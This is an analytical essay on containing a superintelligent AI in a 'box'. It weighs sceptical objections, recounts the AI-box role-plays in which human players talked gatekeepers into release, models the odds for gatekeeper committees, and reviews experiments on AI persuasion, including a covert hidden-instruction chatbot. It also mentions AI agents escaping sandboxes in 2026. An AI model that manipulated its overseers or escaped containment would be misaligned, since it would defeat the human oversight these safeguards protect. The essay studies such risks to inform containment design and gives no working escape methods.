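Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making an AI safe through its training or design, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. So a less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Their comparison did not include boxes, but this is the best argument for having one, because a training mistake that gives an AI bad goals does not also weaken the box.

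Superintelligence could itself be the shared cause of failure. Dung and Mai list extreme or sudden growth in capability among the conditions that may defeat several safety methods at once, and such growth might let an AI overcome its training, its monitors and its box. By imagining this, designers can see how many of their apparently separate safeguards depend on the AI being no cleverer than its designers.

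### Failing the test and passing it

A box that would fail against a superintelligence may still hold a weaker AI, and *The AGI Containment Problem* argues for this reason that cheaper measures are worth developing. But developers can't assume that weaker systems will stay contained, since the AI agents that left their sandboxes in 2026 were not superintelligent. Only tests with real systems can show how well a box holds them.

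Passing the test is harder and takes more than argument. Babcock and colleagues cite Schneier's Law, that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break". They think confidence in a container can come only with time and careful review by many independent experts, so they wanted the work to begin long before anyone needed the container. A fault tree cannot replace this review. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods assume analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is reasonable for well-understood machinery but not for general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. If analysts leave a possible failure out of the tree, the calculation gives it no probability, even though it can still happen.

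Treating escape scenarios as worst-case tests invites the objection that no one can falsify the claim that a box is unsafe, because a critic can always reply that a superintelligence would get around whatever the builders add. The objection is fair against that reply, as it was against Yampolskiy's thesis that every security system eventually fails. If the imagined AI can do anything, every box fails equally and the builders learn nothing about which one to prefer. A useful test has to limit what the AI can do, as Moon and Varshney do with their fixed list of actions.

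Within such limits, people can check the claims. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes three ways to answer someone who expects an adversary to find a harmful action: show that nothing is searching for one, that none exists, or that it is too hard for the adversary to find. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* likewise treats the conditions for a quick escape as facts to establish about each system. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes exercises in which a security researcher takes the place of the AI and sees what is possible. If the researcher gets out, the box is not secure, but a failed attempt shows only that it withstood one human.

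### Why writers withhold methods

Most writers on the boxed AI describe kinds of weakness without giving working escape methods, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations in his role-plays secret. Their general argument does not need a specific method. Publishing one might lead builders to close that one gap and believe the box is safe, when the objection was that its security depended on nobody finding a gap. Other people could also use the method against sandboxes in use today.

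Babcock and colleagues add a reason specific to AI, which is that the contained AI might read published research. Information about the safeguards, the software or the researchers could help it plan an escape. Security engineers usually disapprove of defences that rely on secrecy, but Babcock and colleagues think secrecy is more practical here because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. This argument is weaker for an AI descended from today's language models, because its training text could include descriptions of its own containment.

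Secrecy also hinders the independent review they consider essential. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure for models of AI risk, in which some readers see more detail than others. For a boxed AI, this would let independent experts examine a suspected escape route while the public saw only a general description. The public could judge the reasoning but would have to trust the experts about whether a particular box had failed.

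## The view that the scenario assumes too much

A worst case is worth preparing for only if it could happen, and some sceptics doubt that this one could. Some think the scenario gives the AI powers no machine could have, at least not in a box, while others think nobody would keep such a machine in a box. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, lends both views some support by concluding that, despite some efforts, nobody has investigated the assumptions behind the story of superintelligence in detail.

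### Whether a sealed mind could become superintelligent

Responding to Chalmers's 2010 paper, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen argued that a mind sealed inside a computer could not become superintelligent, because intelligence depends on having a body and interacting with the world. He also suggested that a machine without values would improve itself more and more slowly, and that values need a rich environment to develop.

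Heylighen's argument challenges assumption 1, that the AI is superintelligent, but only for a boxed AI. It allows for a superintelligence that operates in the world, but implies that builders can't make one that is sealed off from it.

The best recent case for the importance of bodies comes from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human abilities evolved from those of other animals. They write that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind.

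The problem with the first reason is that every agreed example of intelligence is a product of evolution, which had only bodies to work with. The distinction between simulated and actual intelligence may matter to a philosopher of mind, but it offers a gatekeeper little reassurance, because the box still gets opened if a simulated intelligence talks the keeper into it.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, offer the most careful reply. They divide intelligence into motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that none of these requires a body. Prediction needs only data, as language models show. An agent has to act and see what changes to learn about causes, but it can do this in a digital environment with consistent rules. Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go without using a physical board.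 Ma and Narayanan concede that digital environments carry less information than the physical world, and that AI will probably become intelligent through embodiment first.

But the bodiless intelligent agent they imagine browses the internet, writes its own tools and has a human helper who carries out its requests. A box is meant to prevent most of this. They therefore make a good case that an agent can be intelligent without a body, but a weaker one that it can be intelligent without contact with the outside world.

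Chalmers answered Heylighen more directly. If bodies and culture matter, he wrote, builders can supply them, either by giving the AI a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. Simulation would take more computing, and he allowed an extra century for it. The surroundings would also address the worry about values. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied, so an AI raised in the virtual world Chalmers proposed could pass their test, but an oracle that has known only a text terminal would not.

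A simpler reply is that Heylighen's argument concerns how a mind becomes intelligent, while the box only confines it afterwards. A person does not lose their intelligence when they are imprisoned. Developers could train an AI on robots, in simulations or in conversation with millions of users, and confine it only when it began to worry them. But the box would then be less useful, because the AI would already know a lot about people and would have had earlier chances to escape.

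*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) seems to weigh the evidence correctly. It finds convergent evidence that human concepts depend on bodily experience, but concludes that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to claim that a system without a body cannot reach general intelligence.

If the strong claim is true, or minds cannot get much better than ours for some other reason, Chalmers falls back on speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and notes that this would need no better algorithms than human-level minds already have. In a box, such a being would be something like a large team of very well-prepared people. Its advantage would be greatest on the technical route, where it could study software without waiting for a keeper to type.

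### Winning by definition

Critics complain that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and persuading a guard and finding a flaw in a computer both look like intellectual tasks. Critics also complain that anyone who describes a box that might hold will be told that the AI, being superintelligent, would think of a way out.

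*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues this way about several safeguards that people might still have after a superintelligence exists, including the ability to switch it off. It rejects them on the grounds that relying on them underestimates what such a system could do, citing Bostrom's definition. Its further reasons, for instance that the system would anticipate attempts to shut it down, are also claims about what anything so intelligent would manage to do.

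The definition of superintelligence supports much less than this. It only compares the AI with people, and an AI could be better than every human at a task and still fail at it, just as the best high jumper in the world cannot jump over a house.

The point holds even for a definition that seems to favour escape. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A box is an environment, and getting out could be a goal. But as Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain, the mathematical version of this definition is a weighted average. In simplified form,

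intelligence = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

Here *s* is the agent's success in each environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight of that environment, which is larger for simpler environments. The weights add up to 1. If sealed boxes have a total weight of 0.001 (an invented figure), an agent that fails in all of them loses at most 0.001 from its score, so it could come very close to the maximum without ever getting out. Whether it gets out also depends on the box, which no definition of intelligence describes.

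A more radical objection is that "superintelligence" is too unclear to reason about. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone place them on a single scale. They would rather talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. If we presume superintelligence, they write, controlling AI sounds like building "a galaxy brain and then keeping it in a box", which they agree is terrifying. Without that presumption, they think control is much more tractable.

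*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) adds that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that things with many dimensions can often still be ranked. A person is more intelligent than a mouse, even if it is hard to say by how much. The paper also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves winning by definition, because they compare AI with people who have AI's help, so any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement on the human side. I find this persuasive. The comparison is especially unsuitable for a boxed AI, because the keepers cannot safely rely on the machine they are guarding for advice about whether to release it. They would need help from another AI that they had reason to trust.

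The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a milder version of the objection with Chalmers, worrying that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on people. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. The abilities that matter most for the boxed AI are influencing people and finding faults in machines. The scenario can drop the word "superintelligent" and suppose an AI far better than any human at one or both. This weaker version of assumption 1 avoids the objection that the AI wins by definition, but it leaves open whether those abilities would be enough for it to get out.

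### How far anyone can predict a person

Assumption 3 is partly that the AI could learn enough about people to make use of them, and Chalmers thought that reading human texts would be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger suggestion from the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky, that AI might one day understand human behaviour perfectly and know "exactly what words to say" to make people do what it wants.

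Dominitz and Manski, who are economists, explain why more data may not bring anyone closer to this. Some gaps in knowledge, which they call identification problems, do not shrink as a sample grows. Their examples include election polls in the United States, where fewer than 2% of the people approached commonly respond. The true level of support for a candidate is

(support among respondents × response rate) + (support among everyone else × the remaining share)

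If 2% respond and half of them support the candidate, true support could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Polling a million more people at the same response rate does not narrow that range. Pollsters get a precise answer by assuming something about the people who did not respond, and they cannot tell from the poll itself whether the assumption is true.

Another gap is that nobody can observe what the same person would have done in different circumstances, such as how a patient would have responded to a treatment they did not take. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's dominant kind of AI will handle such problems better than people do. They are writing about surveys and medical trials, but the same difficulty applies to predicting how a gatekeeper would respond. Text records how people responded to what they were told, not how they would have responded to something else, and almost none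 of it describes a person guarding a superintelligence.

However, Dominitz and Manski also say that a different type of data can help, and an AI in conversation can get some of that data by asking the keeper questions. The AI also doesn't need an exact prediction, since people persuade one another every day by trying something, watching the reaction and adjusting.

Chalmers's argument also faces a difficulty that better prediction would not remove. A keeper who has resolved to refuse every request is very easy to predict, but the prediction is no use to the AI. The argument works only if something would lead this keeper to open the box and the AI could work out what it is.

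Narayanan and Kapoor argued that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by chance in the events themselves, and that trained people already perform close to the limit this sets. They therefore made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The results so far on forecasting are hard to read:

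- The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, put the best AI systems level with people who have exceptional forecasting records.
- Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.
- *AI forecasting in 2026* noted that professionals still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard.
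- Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested reliably beat the market price it was given.

We would expect parity between AI and people if Narayanan and Kapoor's limit holds, but we would also see it if AI were still improving and in the process of overtaking people. Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. However, those experiments concerned policy views and charitable gifts, which fall well short of acting seriously against one's own interests.

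*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that we often mistake a human limit for a limit of nature. Its example is predicting protein structure, where people levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's guess about where the limit lies. But predicting a gatekeeper differs from predicting a protein, because the gatekeeper knows that somebody is trying to do it.

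Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the much stronger claim that mathematics rules out any AI equal to human intelligence. According to a review by Simon (2023), their central premise is that AI cannot adequately model complex dynamical systems, from which they conclude that machines will never master human language or social life. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they show only that such an AI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. Language models also give a reason to doubt the conclusion, because they pass the Turing test, as Ma and Narayanan point out, and were built without a faithful model of the brain.

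If people are only partly predictable, the AI can't count on the human route working. That is a serious problem for Chalmers's claim that the AI would "almost certainly" get out, but much less of a problem for the claim that it might. The technical route hardly depends on predicting people.

### Whether anyone would keep it sealed

The second group of sceptics includes some of the people who most fear superintelligence. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares from If Anyone Builds It, answers "They won't." Fifteen years ago, they write, people assumed that anyone building an advanced AI would lock it away with highly trained gatekeepers. Today developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, let it run code and give it access to email and calendars, because an AI with more access makes more money, and a company that kept its AI tightly sealed would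 lose to a more reckless one.

This objection concerns the scenario's setting, so it would still apply even if all six assumptions were true of some future machine. Developers provide the channel (assumption 4) and open much of the box (assumption 5) before the AI has asked for anything.

One reply is that developers do still use boxes, at least for testing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*, written after the incidents of 2026, describes an OpenAI sandbox meant to contain the models. The sandbox had limited internet access so that the models could download software tools, which made it much less strict than the locked room of the thought experiment.

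Another reply is that a sealed AI might be valuable enough to justify the trouble. *An AI-in-a-box success model* proposes an oracle with very short outputs, little information about its operators and frequent restarts that erase its memory. People would make the long-term plans themselves and ask the oracle only technical questions whose answers they could check quickly. The paper's example is a method for predicting short-term stock prices, which people could check within days by seeing whether it made money.

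Yudkowsky and Soares think even this kind of box would fail if the AI did useful work. They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who builds technology to its designs. If the designs are beyond human understanding, Alice will be doing many things she does not understand, and the AI can in effect act in the world through her without having to manipulate her. Limiting the AI to questions whose answers can be checked quickly avoids some of this danger, but it rules out the work people most wanted a superintelligence for. A quick check also shows only that an invention does what people asked for, not that it does nothing else.

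Neither precaution deals with rivals. *An AI-in-a-box success model* acknowledges that another team might build an unsafe AI a little later, but its illustrative plan doesn't detail how to stop them. Yampolskiy held that people should never release the AI. Chalmers replied that it was probably inevitable that somebody would eventually build an unconfined one, and that it would be better if the first were benign.

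Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about competition. They argue that races to cut corners on safety are common in industrial history and that regulation has often ended them, as it did with steamboats and meatpacking. They found that the safer self-driving car companies had also done better commercially. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and they concede that a company could be powerful enough to do enormous damage before its carelessness ruined it. They also don't expect strict gatekeeping to last. If a person has to approve every action of an AI, they write, that person tends to start approving actions without scrutiny, or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer measures such as monitoring, automatic shutdown and giving each system only the access it needs for its task.

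Those measures amount to a looser box, and the thought experiment can be restated for it. The AI starts with some tools, a little internet access and many users instead of a single trained gatekeeper, and the question is whether it could gain more access than its developers intended. An AI that could escape the locked room could presumably escape the looser box too, but an escape from the looser box is only weak evidence that the AI could escape the locked room.

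## What the AI-box role-plays showed about persuading a gatekeeper

Companies may no longer run their AI in anything like a locked room, but the scenario is easy to act out. In an *AI-box role-play*, one person plays the boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They talk by text, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out. People have played the game since 2002, and some gatekeepers have let the AI out despite being sure beforehand that they could not be persuaded.

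### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue ends with a bet. The sceptical speaker insists he can say no whatever the AI tells him. The other speaker offers to play the AI for at least two hours in a private chat channel, and to pay him $10 if he still refuses to let the AI out at the end.

Yudkowsky had already made this bet with real people. In July 2002, he told a mailing list that he had played twice (*AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky 2002). According to his rules page for the game, he played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out.

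One member of the list called the exercise ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would convince them against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong.

Yudkowsky described three more games in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun offering him thousands of dollars (he mentions $5,000) if he could persuade them to let him out of the box. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three games, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

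Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is too few games to estimate his chance of winning precisely. If his chance was the same in each game, the 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 15% to about 95%.

Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums but only one of the three played for large sums. This is weak evidence that higher stakes make gatekeepers harder to persuade, because if the stakes made no difference, three wins spread at random over five games would still include both small-stakes games 3 times in 10. The gatekeepers also differed. Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who wanted to rely on a box and could not imagine an AI persuading them, but he thought the later challengers were mostly just curious.

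### What the rules were for

The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full set of rules after the second game, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules from the start. Most of the rules exclude ways of winning other than persuasion.

| Rule | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must talk to the AI player for the agreed minimum time | Winning by walking away or ignoring the screen |
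| The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game | Bribery and real intimidation |
| Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts | Winning by a trick of wording |
| A single gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI | Escape through lax security, such as a janitor with a phone |
| Neither player reveals what they said, unless both agree | Readers deciding afterwards that they would have refused |

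The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including being illogical, dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The gatekeeper also settles disputes about the rules and announces any release, so the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. Yudkowsky thought that getting this consent would itself show something.

Yudkowsky did not want the game to be balanced. He told another member of the list that both sides should have a fair chance in role-playing, but that if the AI player had turned out to have no chance at all, this would have been a valid answer to the question.

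Some of the rules make the AI player's task harder than a real AI's would be. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper decides outright to release it, so the gatekeeper can accept a gift that a real AI could obviously use to escape and still not lose. The AI player also has only a few hours.

Other rules make the AI player's task easier. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on something the AI has supplied, and may also decide how the AI was built. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the players skip ahead a week, and the gatekeeper isn't allowed to actually consult friends. A real gatekeeper could sleep on the decision and ask other people about it, which are two of the best defences against a persuasive stranger.

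### Games by other players

The most detailed later accounts come from a player known as Tuxedage, who lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, posted that September, he reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. He had tightened the rules so that gatekeepers could no longer browse other websites during the game or send one-letter replies without reading the AI's messages.

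The gatekeeper he beat, SoundLogic, had been curious to play because he couldn't imagine what argument might work on him. When a reader later asked whether he still stood by the release, SoundLogic wrote that after a fair bit of thought he did not, although the decision had been more than a momentary lapse. With a real AI, he would have changed his mind too late, which is a good reason to require a long delay between a keeper's decision to open the box and its opening.

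Later that month Tuxedage, in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, reported losing twice as the AI. The stakes in each game were $300 to play and $750 if he won. His first opponent, Alexei, worried that an AI player who could invent facts about the imagined world might win too easily, so they agreed that the gatekeeper would decide those facts. Alexei held out for two and a half hours but said he had come close to losing and believed he would have lost under the original rules. The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours.

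All three players had made forecasts:

| Game | Gatekeeper's estimate that Tuxedage would win | Tuxedage's own estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Alexei | 2% | 90% (before the rule change) | Gatekeeper won |
| Against the anonymous player | less than 1% | 85% | Gatekeeper won |

If Tuxedage's estimates had been right and the games independent, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both (0.10 × 0.15). He was probably overconfident, even allowing for the rule change. The gatekeepers thought they had been overconfident too. After their games, they put his chance of beating an average person at 80% and 90%. But neither gatekeeper gave in, and their change of mind rests on their impression of how close they came to doing so.

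Tuxedage gave his overall record as three wins and three losses. The record includes at least one win as gatekeeper, so it does not show how often AI players win. He advised that gatekeepers should win by default, and he was unsure whether his victory as the AI came from skill or luck.

Other players have had mixed results too. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, Pinkgothic (2015) reported winning as the AI and, unusually, published the conversation. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* (2022) describes a loss by an AI player who had prepared a new strategy. Justin Corwin ran a longer series with no time limit, according to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where many players report their games. He approached the gatekeepers himself and won many but not all of the games.

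In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, Datawitch (2024) described losing to a housemate, Ra, with no money at stake. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible, but gave in after about four hours. Ra knew Datawitch well, an advantage most AI players did not have with their gatekeepers. But Datawitch argued that a real AI might know as much about a person if it could read their private messages.

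### Secrecy and what it costs

Yudkowsky explained on the mailing list that he did not want everyone reading the transcript and saying they wouldn't have been convinced. This worry is reasonable, because an AI player might have taken a different approach with a different gatekeeper. Datawitch adds that the conversation with Ra included things Datawitch would not want to publish, and that it would have gone differently if either of them had expected an audience.

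Ron Garret, a critic of the game, objected that keeping experimental data secret is "anathema to science". He thought the most likely explanation of Yudkowsky's wins was that the players had conspired to report them. One of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers answered that they had used no unfair tricks and had followed the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. Garret replied that nobody could check this either. He later played as the AI and lost.

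A hoax seems unlikely, because a hoaxer would have had little reason to report two losses, and other people have since reported wins. Outside readers have also checked some of Tuxedage's conversations. Alexei read the log of the anonymous gatekeeper's game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and another reader did the same for the game against SoundLogic. This is a good compromise because it rebuts the charge of fraud without publishing anything private.

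Even if every report is honest, the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether whatever persuaded the gatekeeper would also persuade someone guarding a real AI. The cryptographer Hal Finney (2002), writing in the same thread as Yudkowsky, was impressed by the first two games but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. He asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the commitment was.

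Some gatekeepers may have had a reason to lose. One reader of Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper who worries about AI might welcome a result that makes other people take the danger seriously. Such a person could play honestly and still give in more easily than a guard whose mistake might end in disaster.

The published games are also a poor sample. Volunteers came mostly from a small community already interested in the dangers of AI, and Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders as his last two opponents. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper but never posted about it because the result seemed too predictable. If many other gatekeepers also left their wins unreported, the published record makes AI players look more successful than they are.

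Two more readers offered to play gatekeeper, staking $10,000 against $1,000. Someone playing the AI would break even on that bet with a 1 in 11 chance of winning. One reader turned the offer down because he expected to lose. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### Why not just keep saying no?

A gatekeeper can always win by refusing until the time is up. Yudkowsky quotes people on a web forum who could not believe that anyone had lost. One said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading something else. The rules forbid ignoring the AI player, but a gatekeeper can listen to everything and still refuse.

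Datawitch started with almost this plan, intending to admit that the AI was right if necessary and refuse anyway. The strategy always works on paper, but it does not protect people who abandon it halfway through. Alexei drew a similar lesson from a game he won. He had thought he was safe because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him, and he later decided this was a terrible way to estimate the risk.

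Refusing everything is also a strange policy for a real gatekeeper. The people Yudkowsky was arguing with planned to release the AI once it had convinced them it was safe, so they had already agreed to let it try to persuade them. A gatekeeper who always refuses can't be persuaded, but then either someone else must decide when to release the AI or no one will.

Sceptics compare the gatekeeper to a prison guard. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says the AI player succeeds about half the time, finds this surprising, and doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a real guard into releasing him within a few hours. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that prisoners generally can't talk their way out, so keeping a human-level intelligence in a box is not too hard if people really try. It adds that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew they were talking to him, not a superintelligence.

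The comparison with prison guards is a fair warning against reading too much into the AI players' wins. But the rules allow the gatekeeper to release the AI, and a prison guard has no right to release anyone. A parole board is a closer match because it has to listen to prisoners and sometimes should release them. The prison example is therefore most useful as design advice that the people who talk to the AI should not be able to release it.

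If a person can persuade a determined gatekeeper, a superintelligence that is better at persuasion presumably could too, but a person's failure doesn't show that the superintelligence would fail. The AI players' wins would therefore be more informative than their losses if the gatekeepers had been as determined as real ones, but nobody knows whether they were. The games showed that a gatekeeper who expects to hold out can give in to conversation alone, but they can't be used to estimate how often a trained gatekeeper would give in when the danger was real.

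### More than one gatekeeper

An obvious improvement is to make the AI persuade several people. Anders Sandberg (2002), who later co-wrote the paper on oracles, suggested on the mailing list that a committee act as gatekeeper. He also suggested a story that would give the players stronger reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky's page lists several versions of the committee for other people to try.

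Suppose there are three gatekeepers and each would give in 10% of the time. (The figure is invented, since the games don't supply one.) If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A committee of three gatekeepers is a hundred times safer than a single gatekeeper, but only if release requires all three. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, each member can physically free the AI but is not allowed to do so alone. The AI then needs to persuade only one member to break the rules, so the committee is less safe than a single gatekeeper.

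| What it takes to open the box | Chance if the three decide independently | Chance if one shared weakness decides for all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.1% | 10% |
| Any two agree | 2.8% | 10% |
| Any one acts alone | 27% | 10% |

The last column shows the case Dung and Mai warned about, in which a shared weakness makes the extra safeguards useless. Datawitch thought the weakness Ra had exploited was common among people, if not universal. If this one player's opinion is right, the three chances are far from independent.

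There are other reasons to doubt that the members decide independently. They face the same AI, which can use what it learns from talking to the first to approach the second. They probably had similar training and got their information about the AI from the same place. They also influence one another. If each member alone would give in 10% of the time, but the second's chance rises to 50% once the first has given in and the third's to 70% once both have, the chance that all three give in is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.5%, which is 35 times the 0.1% chance for independent members.

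A member who suspects manipulation can also warn the others. In the version where the AI may speak to each member in secret, Yudkowsky lets members tell the others about those conversations, truthfully or not. A project could also choose members with different backgrounds and give some of them no contact with the AI. Those members would have to judge the case from evidence that their colleagues could not have got from the AI, or the AI would still be persuading them indirectly.

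## How persuasive AI systems are in experiments

Since the early role-plays, researchers have measured how much AI systems can persuade people through text, in experiments with thousands of participants, control groups and published results. None of the participants was guarding anything, but most boxed AIs would communicate through text, and these experiments are the best evidence so far of what an AI can do with it.

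### AI against expert human persuaders

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data. They did not tell participants whether they were typing with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

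Three of the experiments were about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the shift with the control group's. To find strong opponents for the AI, they drew on three groups of people. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the top tenth. They recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies and were paid to prepare. The researchers also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

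| Human persuaders | Number | Their average effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The highest estimate for any individual debater or online worker was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9.

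The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote almost 300 words and replied at once. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The keepers of a boxed AI could easily impose the same limits and still have a system that answers questions. But this would only bring the AI down to the level of a very good human persuader, and human players have talked gatekeepers into releasing them.

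The AI's advantage in the experiments seems to have come mostly from giving people more information than a human could type in the time. That is an impressive ability, but it is different from the deep insight Chalmers imagined, with which an AI works out what would lead its particular keepers to open the exit. Participants were also poor at noticing when the information was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. This should worry a keeper who expects to notice when the AI is lying, although an expert keeper could check more than these participants could.

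When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading is less reassuring for a gatekeeper than for a democracy, because a gatekeeper has to be persuaded only once to let the AI out. It gives some support to requiring a delay before anyone opens the box, but nobody measured how much of the effect remained after a day or a week, which is about as long as an impatient team would wait.

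### Donations and petitions

To let an AI out, a gatekeeper has to act as well as agree. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more, about three times the canvassers' increase. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

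Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. People counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

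The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. So even if we measured very precisely how far an AI can shift a keeper's opinion, we might learn little about whether the keeper would open the box.

The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did. If gatekeepers are similar, the main worry is a gatekeeper who already half believes that the AI should be free but has not acted on it, rather than a sceptic whom the AI slowly wins over. A project could ask candidates about this belief before giving anyone the job.

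### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an AI could change people's minds without telling them it was trying to. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of these voters used a version with hidden instructions to argue, whenever it could do so naturally, against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

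The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this question may have been zero. The covert argument had a small effect on a broader measure that combined three questions. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The 21 points mean that, out of every hundred people, about 21 more ended up on the AI's side of a yes-or-no question. But the average person moved only about half a step on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Half a step changed so many answers because many people had started near the dividing line. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it.

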